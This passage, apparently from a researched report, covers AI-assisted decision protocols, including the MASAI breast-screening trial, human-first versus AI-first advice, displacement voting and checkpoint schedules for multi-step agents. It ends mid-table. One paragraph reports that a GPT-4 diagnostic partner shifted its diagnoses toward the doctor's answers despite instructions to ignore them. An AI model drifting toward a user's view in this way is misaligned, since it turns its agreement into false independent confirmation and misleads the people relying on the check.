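The experiments described so far used photographs and past patients. The MASAI trial tested a rule for dividing cases in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, with real patients and two years of follow-up. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with a low computer-generated risk score, and two read those with a high score. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

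The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the results for the 105,915 women in the analysis:

| | Screening with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
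| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by about 44%. If workload was measured in readings, about 88% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist.

The trial tested whether screening with AI was non-inferior to double reading, meaning that its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher, a margin set in advance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so screening with AI met the non-inferiority criterion. But the interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) overstates the result by crediting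 AI with a 12% reduction. Non-inferiority is still valuable because the hospitals achieved it with far fewer readings.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous. With groups of equal size, the percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, while interval cancers differed by only about 11. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared as interval cancers within the two years. Some may be dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early, and others may be tumours that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes early detection of dangerous tumours more plausible. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89, though the researchers report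 this comparison only descriptively.

Random assignment makes it likely that the AI-supported procedure as a whole caused the gain in sensitivity. It can't show which part was responsible, because the AI group had both the risk scores and the marks. The marks may have helped radiologists see tumours they would have missed, or the scores may have led them to read high-risk mammograms more carefully. The saving in work is easier to attribute to the allocation rule, since marking a suspicious area doesn't remove a second reading. To separate the two effects on cancer detection, a trial would need one group with the allocation rule but no marks, and another with marks but two radiologists reading every mammogram.

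In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A less accurate AI could give a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, which would remove the second reader who might have caught it.

Screening programmes can also count the AI as the second reader when it agrees with the first radiologist, and have a second radiologist read the mammogram only when it disagrees. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes a simulation of this rule on more than 280,000 past mammography examinations. The rule maintained screening performance and removed up to 87% of second human readings.

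### Separating the roles entirely

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists, to have AI alone read the cases on which it is confident and leave the rest to clinicians. Clinicians would see the AI's prediction only when they were unsure. In a stricter version, they would never see it, so only the AI or only a clinician would judge each case. Agarwal and colleagues likewise conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly handle cases separately.

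The argument for dividing cases between radiologists and AI is that they make partly different mistakes, and combining their judgements on one case can lose the benefit of that difference. A radiologist who never sees the AI's uncertain predictions can't double-count the evidence behind them. She also saves the time she would have spent on cases that the AI handles better.

One objection is that a confident AI can still miss disease. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a review of 21 studies, advises against relying on an AI's negative result alone to rule out a significant finding. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and an AI detects eight of them and clears 900 of the 990 healthy patients. Its all-clear is right for 900 of the 902 patients it clears, or 99.8%, even though it misses one sick patient in five. If 200 of the 1,000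 patients were sick, the same AI would miss 40 of them, and its all-clear would be right only about 95% of the time. A threshold that is safe in a screening programme may therefore be unsafe in an emergency department, where more patients are sick.

The evidence for leaving cases to the AI alone is also limited. Eighteen of those 21 studies looked back at existing cases, only one was a randomised trial, and none measured patient outcomes. AI assistance also sometimes helps human readers. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate scans. With AI, they detected slightly more of the significant cancers (96.8% instead of 94.3%) and raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that separated the roles completely would give up gains like these.

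According to the same review, a radiologist must supervise every AI-supported reading, partly because someone has to answer for a missed diagnosis. This requirement rules out full separation and may bring back the problem that separation was meant to solve. If the radiologist has to check every reading the AI is confident about, she sees the AI's answer again and saves little time. Hospitals could have her check a random sample instead, which would show how often the AI is wrong without making her repeat all its work.

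Separation may also weaken the skills of the people who receive the difficult cases. According to the review, trainees who rely on AI may not learn to search an image themselves. If the AI takes every straightforward X-ray, a trainee will see few normal lungs to compare with a doubtful one. An experienced radiologist may become slower at routine cases and then have to read all of them when the system goes down. Hospitals could guard against this by giving people some of the easy cases for practice, though this would use up some of the time the AI saves.

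## Who judges first, and who sees whose answer

If a company wants the employee and the agent to judge the same pair of records, for instance because a wrong merge would be expensive, it has to decide who answers first and who sees whose answer. Most research on this question comes from medicine, where doctors and AI systems judge the same scan or heart trace.

### Three protocols for one decision

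Researchers have compared three ways of arranging a single decision:

- Advice at once (also called AI-first): the employee sees the two records and the agent's answer together, then decides.
- Human-first: the employee records her own answer, then sees the agent's, and may change her mind.
- Displacement: the employee records her answer and never sees the agent's. Software compares the two. If they match, the answer stands. If they differ, a colleague judges the pair without seeing either answer. On a yes-or-no question the colleague must agree with one of them, so the majority decides.

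Showing the agent's advice at once is quickest, but the employee may adopt the agent's answer without forming her own. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer seen "anchoring". In the human-first protocol, she may instead cling to her own initial answer. Displacement avoids both problems but needs a second person. The MASAI trial also brought in a second radiologist, but it did so when the risk score was high, whether or not anyone disagreed. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) took the name "displacement" from the designer James Pierce, who uses "displacing" for moving a technology out of its usual place.

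### Accuracy on paper

Cabitza and colleagues estimate how accurate each protocol will be from three numbers. H and A are the accuracy of the people and of the AI working alone. R stands for appropriate reliance, and in the formulas it is the chance that a person who disagrees with the AI ends up with the right answer.

Let H be 0.8 and A be 0.9, as for the employee and the agent in the earlier example. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a pair of records that misleads one of them is no more likely than any other pair to mislead the other. The 200 pairs then divide like this:

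| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employee right | 144 pairs, HA = 0.72 | 16 pairs, H(1 − A) = 0.08 |
| Employee wrong | 36 pairs, (1 − H)A = 0.18 | 4 pairs, (1 − H)(1 − A) = 0.02 |

They disagree on 52 pairs, a share of

D = H(1 − A) + (1 − H)A = 0.26

Human-first and displacement both get the 144 pairs right and the 4 pairs wrong, provided that nobody drops an answer on learning that the AI agrees with it. They differ only in who settles the 52 disputed pairs. Under human-first, the employee does, and she is right with probability R. Under displacement, a colleague with the same accuracy as the employee does, and is right with probability H:

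Human-first = HA + D × R

Displacement = HA + D × H

If R is 0.6, human-first scores 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.6 = 0.876 and displacement scores 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.8 = 0.928, or about 175 and 186 of the 200 pairs. Displacement's score minus human-first's is D × (H − R). As long as the employee and the agent sometimes disagree, displacement scores higher exactly when H is greater than R, meaning that a fresh judgement is more reliable than the first person's reconsidered one. The AI's accuracy affects the size of the gap but not which protocol scores higher.

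For immediate advice, Cabitza and colleagues use the larger of R and A, which is 0.90 here. Displacement does better than immediate advice, and human-first does worse.

Displacement works like a majority vote of two people and an AI, except that the second person is asked only when the first person and the AI disagree. The AI can improve the result even if it is less accurate than the people. In an example from *Five Degrees of Separation*, experts who are right 85% of the time reach about 90% with the help of an AI that is right only 70% of the time.

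The vote can also hold back a strong AI, because two people who make the same mistake outvote it. Setting the displacement formula equal to A and solving shows that displacement beats the AI alone only if

A < H² / (H² + (1 − H)²)

For people who are 80% accurate, the limit is an agent accuracy of 94%. If the company buys an agent that gets 97% of the pairs right, displacement gets only 95% right, because the votes of the employee and her colleague make the result less accurate than the agent alone.

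The extra accuracy also requires more human judgements. Displacement takes one per pair plus another for each disagreement, an average of 1.26 per pair, or 252 for the 200 pairs. Giving advice at once takes one per pair. Cabitza and colleagues count two per pair for human-first, because the person answers twice. But the person has nothing to reconsider when the agent agrees, so human-first would also average 1.26 if the software returned only the disputed pairs.

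### Where the formulas break down

The example assumes that the colleague is as accurate on the disputed pairs as on the others, which is unlikely. The employee herself is right on only 16 of the 52, and whatever misled her, such as a missing date of birth, may mislead her colleague too. If the two always made the same mistakes, the colleague would repeat the employee's answer every time and displacement would score 0.80, the same as the employee alone. For displacement to beat human-first in this example, the colleague must get more than 60% of the disputed pairs right, and more than 69% for it to beat 0.90. As with the deferral rule, the company should measure the colleague's accuracy on the pairs she would receive.

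The formula for advice at once has a different fault, which is that it can never give a result below the AI's own accuracy, A. Cabitza and colleagues treat A as the minimum because someone who accepts all the advice scores A. But real teams often score less, as the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found. When the employee reviewed every proposal, the team got 172 pairs right, which would put advice at once at 0.86, the lowest of the three.

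### Four medical studies

Cabitza and colleagues applied the protocols to four sets of diagnoses that medical staff made in online questionnaires about past cases. Fourteen radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 MRI scans of knees. Forty-four doctors at a university hospital in Siena read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Sixteen orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays. In the largest study, 256 specialists and trainees judged up to 90 short endoscopy videos of the gut.

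| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice at once | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement scored highest in three of the four studies, but nobody worked under it in any of them. The researchers simulated it by picking one participant's unaided answer at random and comparing it with the AI's. If the two differed, they used another participant's unaided answer to the same case. This method accounts for cases that mislead everybody, since both human answers come from real people looking at the same image. Like other methods that recombine answers, it leaves out changes in behaviour. For example, a radiologist who knows that software will catch her disagreements with the AI may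 read less carefully.

The AI in the MRI and ECG studies was also simulated, with its answers set in advance to reach a chosen accuracy. People actually worked under the other two protocols, though only these two studies included immediate advice.

Cabitza and colleagues report that displacement was significantly better than every other protocol in the MRI and endoscopy studies, but they overstate the certainty. They calculated the margin of error for displacement from the number of simulation runs, which they could increase at will, not from the number of readers or cases. With only 14 radiologists, the true margin for the MRI result is wider. Displacement also used two people where the other protocols used one, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of hiding the AI's answer from that of a second opinion.

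The ECG study fits the limit on majority voting. When readers are right 54% of the time, displacement can beat only an AI that is less than 58% accurate, and the AI in this study was 70% accurate. Displacement scored 63% because the readers often outvoted the AI. Readers who saw the advice immediately reached 82%, well above either the readers or the AI alone.

The formulas picked the best protocol in all four studies. The paper compares predicted with actual accuracy only for that winner, where the two were within five percentage points of each other. Putting the reported H, A and R into the other formula gives a less flattering picture:

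| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first, by the formula | 70% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
| Human-first, observed | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement, by the formula | 87% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Displacement, recombined answers | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The displacement formula predicts well. It is least accurate for endoscopy, where people and the AI agreed on 74% of cases. They would have agreed on about 68% if their errors had been independent, so they probably found some of the same videos difficult.

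The human-first formula's predictions are off by 7 to 12 points in three of the four studies, probably because the formula applies R only to disagreements, while Cabitza and colleagues measured it across all cases. Their measure counted how often people made good use of the advice, including cases where the AI agreed with a right answer and the person became more confident. In the X-ray study, the measured R was 0.45, but the observed accuracy of 88% implies that the orthopaedists settled roughly three-quarters of their disagreements with the AI correctly. They were almost as reliable when reconsidering a case as a fresh colleague, which is why human-first and displacement performed about equally well. A company that wants to apply the H > R rule should therefore measure R only on disputed cases.

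### When seeing the AI first did better

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) earlier described what appears to be the same ECG study, so the two papers don't provide separate evidence on ECGs. The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to answer before seeing the advice and 23 to see it at once. Average accuracy was 63% to 69% in the first group and 82% to 83% in the second, depending on readers' experience and whether they also saw a written explanation. Novices benefited most. Working alone, they were right on 45% of the traces, but they did as well as the experts when they saw the advice at once.

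ECG readers who saw the AI's advice at once were right on 82% of the traces, which is surprisingly high. Readers alone were right on 54%, the AI was right on 70%, and the two agreed on 61%. Since at most one of them could be right when they disagreed, these figures imply that at least one had the right diagnosis on no more than 82% of the traces. The readers who saw the advice at once must therefore have settled nearly every disagreement correctly or found diagnoses that neither would have reached alone. Looking at a trace with a suggestion in mind may have helped them, but they may also have been better readers to begin with. The groups had similar levels of experience, but the researchers measured unaided accuracy only in the group that answered first.

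The same paper reports a study of 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans with an AI that was 80% accurate. Each radiologist used both protocols, and for half the scans also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. Advice at once did better overall, but most of the difference came from the scans with heat maps:

| Less specialised / more specialised radiologists | Human-first | Advice at once |
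|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 84% / 85% | 81% / 85% |
| AI's answer and heat map | 73% / 80% | 83% / 86% |

The order made little difference without the heat map. With it, radiologists who had already answered became more likely to follow wrong advice. With so few radiologists, no difference between individual conditions was significant, so the reason for the interaction between order and heat map is unclear.

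Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis defend it, even against correct advice. They still recommend the human-first protocol at the start of a project and at regular intervals afterwards, because it is the only way to see how the AI changes people's answers. If nobody records the doctor's first answer, an error the AI caused looks the same as one the doctor would have made anyway.

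### What people do after they have answered

People seem to stick to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI was a working model the company was considering using. Eleven radiologists saw its answers from the start, and eight gave provisional answers first. Those eight made 10,560 judgements and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's answers, or about 5% of the judgements on which they and the AI disagreed.

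Answering first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists in the human-first group agreed 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the group that saw the flag at once. The gap came almost entirely from less serious findings. For critical ones, which need immediate care, the figures were 65% and 67%, perhaps because the radiologists looked at these more carefully whatever the AI showed.

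Fogliato and colleagues also compared accuracy on the findings for which they expected radiologists to agree on the correct answer. When the AI was right, the human-first group was 94% accurate and the group that saw its advice at once was 96% accurate. When the AI was wrong, they were 66% and 62% accurate. Because the AI was usually right, overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% for the human-first group and 91% for the other group.

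The AI alone was 94% accurate, but only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every dog as healthy would have scored 93%. The two groups missed fewer of the findings that were present than the AI did (16% and 17%, compared with 18%), but they raised more false alarms (on 8% and 9% of the absent findings, compared with 6%).

The same pattern appeared in an experiment with non-specialists. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right about the ingredient on 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make them think: they answered first, waited 30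 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked to see it. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom tried two of the designs.

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people in the cognitive forcing conditions and 49% for people who judged the same meals without any AI. Forcing also reduced how often people followed the wrong suggestion, from 64% to 48%, but it undid only part of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so making people wait may work about as well as making them answer first.

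Across all the meals, however, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57% with it, 56% without). If people caught more of the AI's errors, they must have made worse use of its correct suggestions. The averages imply that they got about 67% of the meals right where the AI was correct, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

Both experiments therefore point to the same trade-off. Let *g* be the accuracy that people lose by answering first when the AI is right, and *k* the accuracy that they gain when it is wrong. Answering first pays only if

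k(1 − A) > gA

In the X-ray experiment, *g* was 2 points and *k* was 4, so answering first would improve accuracy only with an AI that is right less than two-thirds of the time. In the meal experiment, *g* was about 5 and *k* was 19, so the limit was about 79%. These estimates are rough, and people might treat a better AI differently. But an agent that is right on 90% of pairs is above both limits, so the employee would probably be less accurate if she answered first. The rule could still suit a company that cares far more about the agent's errors than about hers.

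Answering first may add less time than expected. The two groups of veterinary radiologists both averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, though individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. The benefit also varies by person. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it, forcing significantly reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, from 77% to 57%. The drop among the others, from 50% to 37%, could have been due to chance. Participants also tended to handle the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

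### An AI that adapts to the person

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may answer differently if it is given a doctor's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both having the AI answer first and having the doctor answer first. They studied 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work as a partner in diagnosis. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In one group, they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they wrote down their answers using ordinary medical references, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then revised them. In both groups, the AI could summarize where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

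Two doctors who didn't know the source of each answer graded it on a 19-point scale. The results, as a share of the available points, were:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Participants who saw the AI's answer first scored 3 points higher than those who answered first, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. This was one of several comparisons in what Everett and colleagues call an exploratory study, so the result needs to be replicated.

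The score without AI comes from the first answers of the doctors who then revised them after seeing the AI's advice. This compares the same people before and after advice, but their second look at each case might have improved some answers by itself. After the advice, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The transcripts showed that the AI's answers drifted towards the doctor's when the doctor answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when the AI answered first and in 48% when it could see the doctor's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. The formulas above assume that the person and the AI err independently. This drift breaks that assumption and makes the AI's agreement a weaker check on the doctor's answer, though the doctor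 may still take it as independent confirmation.

The company can easily prevent this fault by running the agent on all 200 pairs before the employee starts, storing its answers, and showing her each one only after she has recorded her own. Neither then influences the other's first answer. Asking a model to ignore something already in the conversation is less reliable, though the evidence for this comes from GPT-4, which later models have long surpassed.

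### A second reader in breast screening

Breast screening already works much like displacement. Where two radiologists read each mammogram, a third person or a panel settles their disagreements through arbitration. If an AI replaces one of the radiologists, its main effect is to trigger another human judgement when it disagrees with the other.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) tested this with real arbitrators, though on past mammograms. The researchers gave 22 readers 8,732 cases that needed arbitration, drawn from the records of 50,000 women at two British centres. After arbitration, the version with AI was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, both at finding cancers and at clearing healthy women. The arbitrators corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found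 only later, between screening rounds or at the next one. The second human's accuracy on disputed cases therefore limits what displacement can gain in practice, as it does in theory.

In a live study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the initial human readers did not see the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have called back, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram. Unlike the colleague in the displacement protocol, the senior readers saw the areas that the AI had marked. The AI could trigger a review only when the initial readers had cleared a woman, not when they had decided to call her back. This suits a programme whose main aim is to find more cancers.

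Counting judgements can understate the work, because settling a disagreement can take longer than an ordinary judgement. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated what would have happened if an AI had replaced one of two past readers. Ordinary readings would have fallen from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration readings would have risen from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time would have fallen by 32%, assuming each arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. On the same assumption, the 52 disputed pairs of customer records would take as long as 260 ordinary ones, and displacement would more than double the work of having the employee judge every pair once. The saving in the hospitals came from removing a human reader, and a company that starts with one employee has no second reader to remove. *Human–AI interaction in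 a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* also warns that estimates from past readings can understate how many disagreements will need arbitration.

### Can a good process make up for weaker people?

The chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Papale, Lopiano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Validating Kasparov's Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis*. They had 16 radiologists each read 18 X-rays for fractures and rate their own confidence, and split them at the median into a strong and a weak half. They then used several rules to combine the radiologists' answers with those of a simulated AI that was 89% accurate. Under one rule, a third reader broke ties between two others. Under another, which they call "Presumptuous", if two readers were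 both accurate enough, the more confident one decided; otherwise, the more accurate one did.

Across all readers, the best rules were 91% to 92% accurate, compared with 82% for the tie-breaking rule. Weak radiologists under the better rules significantly outperformed strong ones under the worse rules. Papale and colleagues conclude that this validates Kasparov's law.

The conclusion is partly circular, because the researchers used the same readings to classify the rules and to compare them. They called a rule "superior" if it beat the radiologists' unaided results on at least two of three measures (accuracy, sensitivity and specificity) and "inferior" if it fell short on at least two. Rules chosen for their high scores will tend to score well when tested on the same data. Some of the inferior rules were also never meant to maximise accuracy. For instance, a rule that requires a second opinion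 only when the first reader sees no fracture is meant to reduce missed fractures, even if it leads to more false alarms.

The split between strong and weak radiologists has a similar weakness. On 18 X-rays, the score of a radiologist whose true accuracy is 80% would typically vary by about 9 percentage points through luck. Some of the "strong" radiologists were probably just lucky with these images and would score closer to the others on a new set. The AI also took part in the decisions, and rules that favour the more accurate party will often pick an AI that is right 89% of the time over a weak radiologist. The weak half's best result, 92%, is only 3 points above the AI's accuracy. Under the best rules, the strong half reached 97%, so skill still mattered.

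The researchers recombined answers that the radiologists had already given, so nobody actually worked under any of these rules. A fairer test would choose the rules and rank the readers on one set of X-rays, then have the same people work under those rules on another set. A company could do this on a small scale by using 100 pairs of records to choose between advice at once, human-first and displacement, and another 100 to check whether the chosen rule still performs best.

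## Where to place checkpoints in a long task

So far, the employee and the agent have judged pairs of records one at a time, and a mistake on one pair has not affected the next. In much of an agent's work, however, each step uses the results of earlier ones. If the agent misreads the date format at step 3 of the clean-up, it will misjudge which customers are inactive at step 12 and email the wrong people at step 25. The company therefore has to decide where the agent should stop for a check.

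### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 30 steps without an error 74% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable does so 21% of the time. This is why an agent that rarely errs on a single step can still fail most long tasks, although agents that repair their own mistakes do better than the formula implies.

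If the employee checks only at the end, she will often find that something went wrong many steps earlier. She then has to search the whole history for the error, and the agent has to repeat everything that followed it. If she checks every step, no error can spread, but she has to interrupt her own work 30 times and saves little or nothing by delegating the job.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

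Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate where between these extremes the checks should go. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, they usually took four steps:

- Confirm: the person compares the current result with what she wanted.
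- Diagnose: if it is wrong, she goes through the steps in order until she finds the first error.
- Correct: she tells the agent what to do differently.
- Redo: the agent repeats the wrong step and everything after it.

Each of these takes time. The best schedule is the one with the lowest expected total. Suppose the person knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

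E(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + B(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and B(i) is the lowest value of E(i, j) for any choice of *j*.

The person always spends time confirming. If steps *i* + 1 to *j* all succeeded, she continues from *j*, and the remaining time is B(j). Otherwise, the first error is at some step *m*. She inspects every step from *i* + 1 to *m* and corrects the error, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. She now knows that everything before *m* is right, so the remaining time is B(m − 1), which accounts for the chance that the redone steps fail again. Zhou and colleagues leave out the correction time when computing a schedule, because someone has to correct each error wherever the checks are.

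### A five-step example

In their example, the five steps succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Each confirmation, each step the person inspects and each step the agent redoes takes one unit of time. A check always follows the last step, so the calculation starts there and works backwards.

If the first four steps are known to be right, only step 5 remains. The person spends one unit confirming it. With probability 0.15 it is wrong, which costs one unit to diagnose and one to redo, and she is then back where she started:

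B(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + B(4))

This gives B(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.5. If only the first three steps are known to be right, she can check after step 4, for an expected time of 3.1, or wait until step 5, for 2.4. Waiting is better. Repeating the calculation for each earlier position gives the full policy:

| Steps known to be right | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
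| 1 to 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 1 and 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 only | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The person should therefore check after step 2 and again after step 5. If the first check shows that step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, the next check moves to step 3. This schedule has an expected time of 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. These totals leave out corrections and the agent's first attempt at each step, which take the same time under any schedule. The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable, and an error there would spoil the most later work.

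### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent. It filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played a cooking game in 16. Each person supervised each task twice with different content, once with checks at the times the model recommended and once with a check only at the end.

Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. People confirmed more often with intermediate checks, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to review. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred the single check.

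Intermediate checks helped almost entirely with early errors, where they reduced the time taken by about 29%. They reduced it by about 2% for errors in the middle of the task and increased it by 4.5% for late errors. This supports the checkpoint after the first hundred customer records, which would reveal a misread date format while there is little to redo.

The comparison changed only the timing of the checks, so it isolates the rule's effect well. But the researchers planted an error in every trial they compared. At the reliability they assumed for the agent, about a third of such tasks would finish without an error, and in those the extra checks would only add time. Real tasks can also contain several errors, and then early checks might save more time.

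The only alternative to the model's schedule that people tried was checking only at the end. In a separate simulation, the researchers placed checks at random and varied their number. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule, which had the same number of checks. When all steps are about equally reliable, a company can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks, without calculating their exact positions.

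Another assumption of the model is that people spot every error at a checkpoint. The eight people in the earlier study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, though in two of these it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. If the employee approves a faulty step, everything built on it looks verified, and she will start her next search for the error too late in the history.

The model counts waiting for the agent as part of the person's time, and waiting made up 78% of the total in the experiment. An employee who does other work while the agent runs loses less when the agent has to redo something, and more when a check interrupts her. Both are reasons to check less often than the model's schedule. The model also measures only time. It counts an email to the wrong customer as a step to redo, although nobody can unsend it, so irreversible actions need approval gates regardless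 of when the other checks happen.

### What changes as agents become more reliable

Zhou and colleagues also calculated schedules for a 16-step image-editing task at different levels of reliability. When each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final one remained.

For rare errors, a rough rule follows from the same costs. Checking every *n* steps costs confirm/*n* per step. If a step fails with probability *q*, an error costs about half an interval of diagnosis and half an interval of redoing, or *q* × *n*/2 × (diagnose + redo) per step. The sum is smallest when

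n = √(2 × confirm / (q × (diagnose + redo)))

With the values for image editing (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one), an agent that errs on 9% of steps needs a check about every 4 steps. At 1% it needs one about every 12 steps, and at 0.1% about every 39. Cutting the error rate to a quarter doubles the number of steps between checks.

Agents have improved by much more than that. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report the best public models reached up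 to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that an agent that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for much real work. If errors arrive at a constant rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task about 81% of the time, while one with a one-hour horizon almost never does. The 27-hour agent's error rate would also be 27 times lower, so its checks could be about five times as far apart. A current agent would probably need few intermediate checks on the experiment's short tasks, which the simulated agent would complete only a third of the time.

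The total number of checks may still grow. If the company gives the better agent tasks 27 times as long and spaces the checks five times as far apart, each task will need about five times as many checks. This is only a rough guide, since a longer stretch of work also takes longer to confirm.

METR's tasks may also make agents look more reliable than they would be in an office. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. An agent that can program for 27 hours may still not know which customer is in a legal dispute. The company should estimate the error rate from its own records and adjust the checks as results come in.

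### Checking the plan and checking the work

A checkpoint can also come before the agent starts the work. If the agent first writes a plan, the employee can correct a misunderstanding without any work to redo, but she can't see errors the agent will make while carrying out the plan.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied both kinds of involvement in everyday tasks such as planning a trip or exchanging currency. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan, which users could edit. The agent then turned the plan into actions in a simulated environment and presented them one step at a time. The researchers assessed the quality of the plan separately from the accuracy of the actions. A company should do the same, because a wrong deletion may come from a bad rule in the plan or from a good rule badly applied, and the two errors need checks at different points.

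Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared more arrangements. Their system takes a research idea through 23 stages, from searching the literature to running experiments and writing a paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics with seven levels of human input, and scored the papers from 1 to 10. A score of 5 or more counted as acceptance:

| Human input | Valid papers | Average score of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
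|---|---|---|---|
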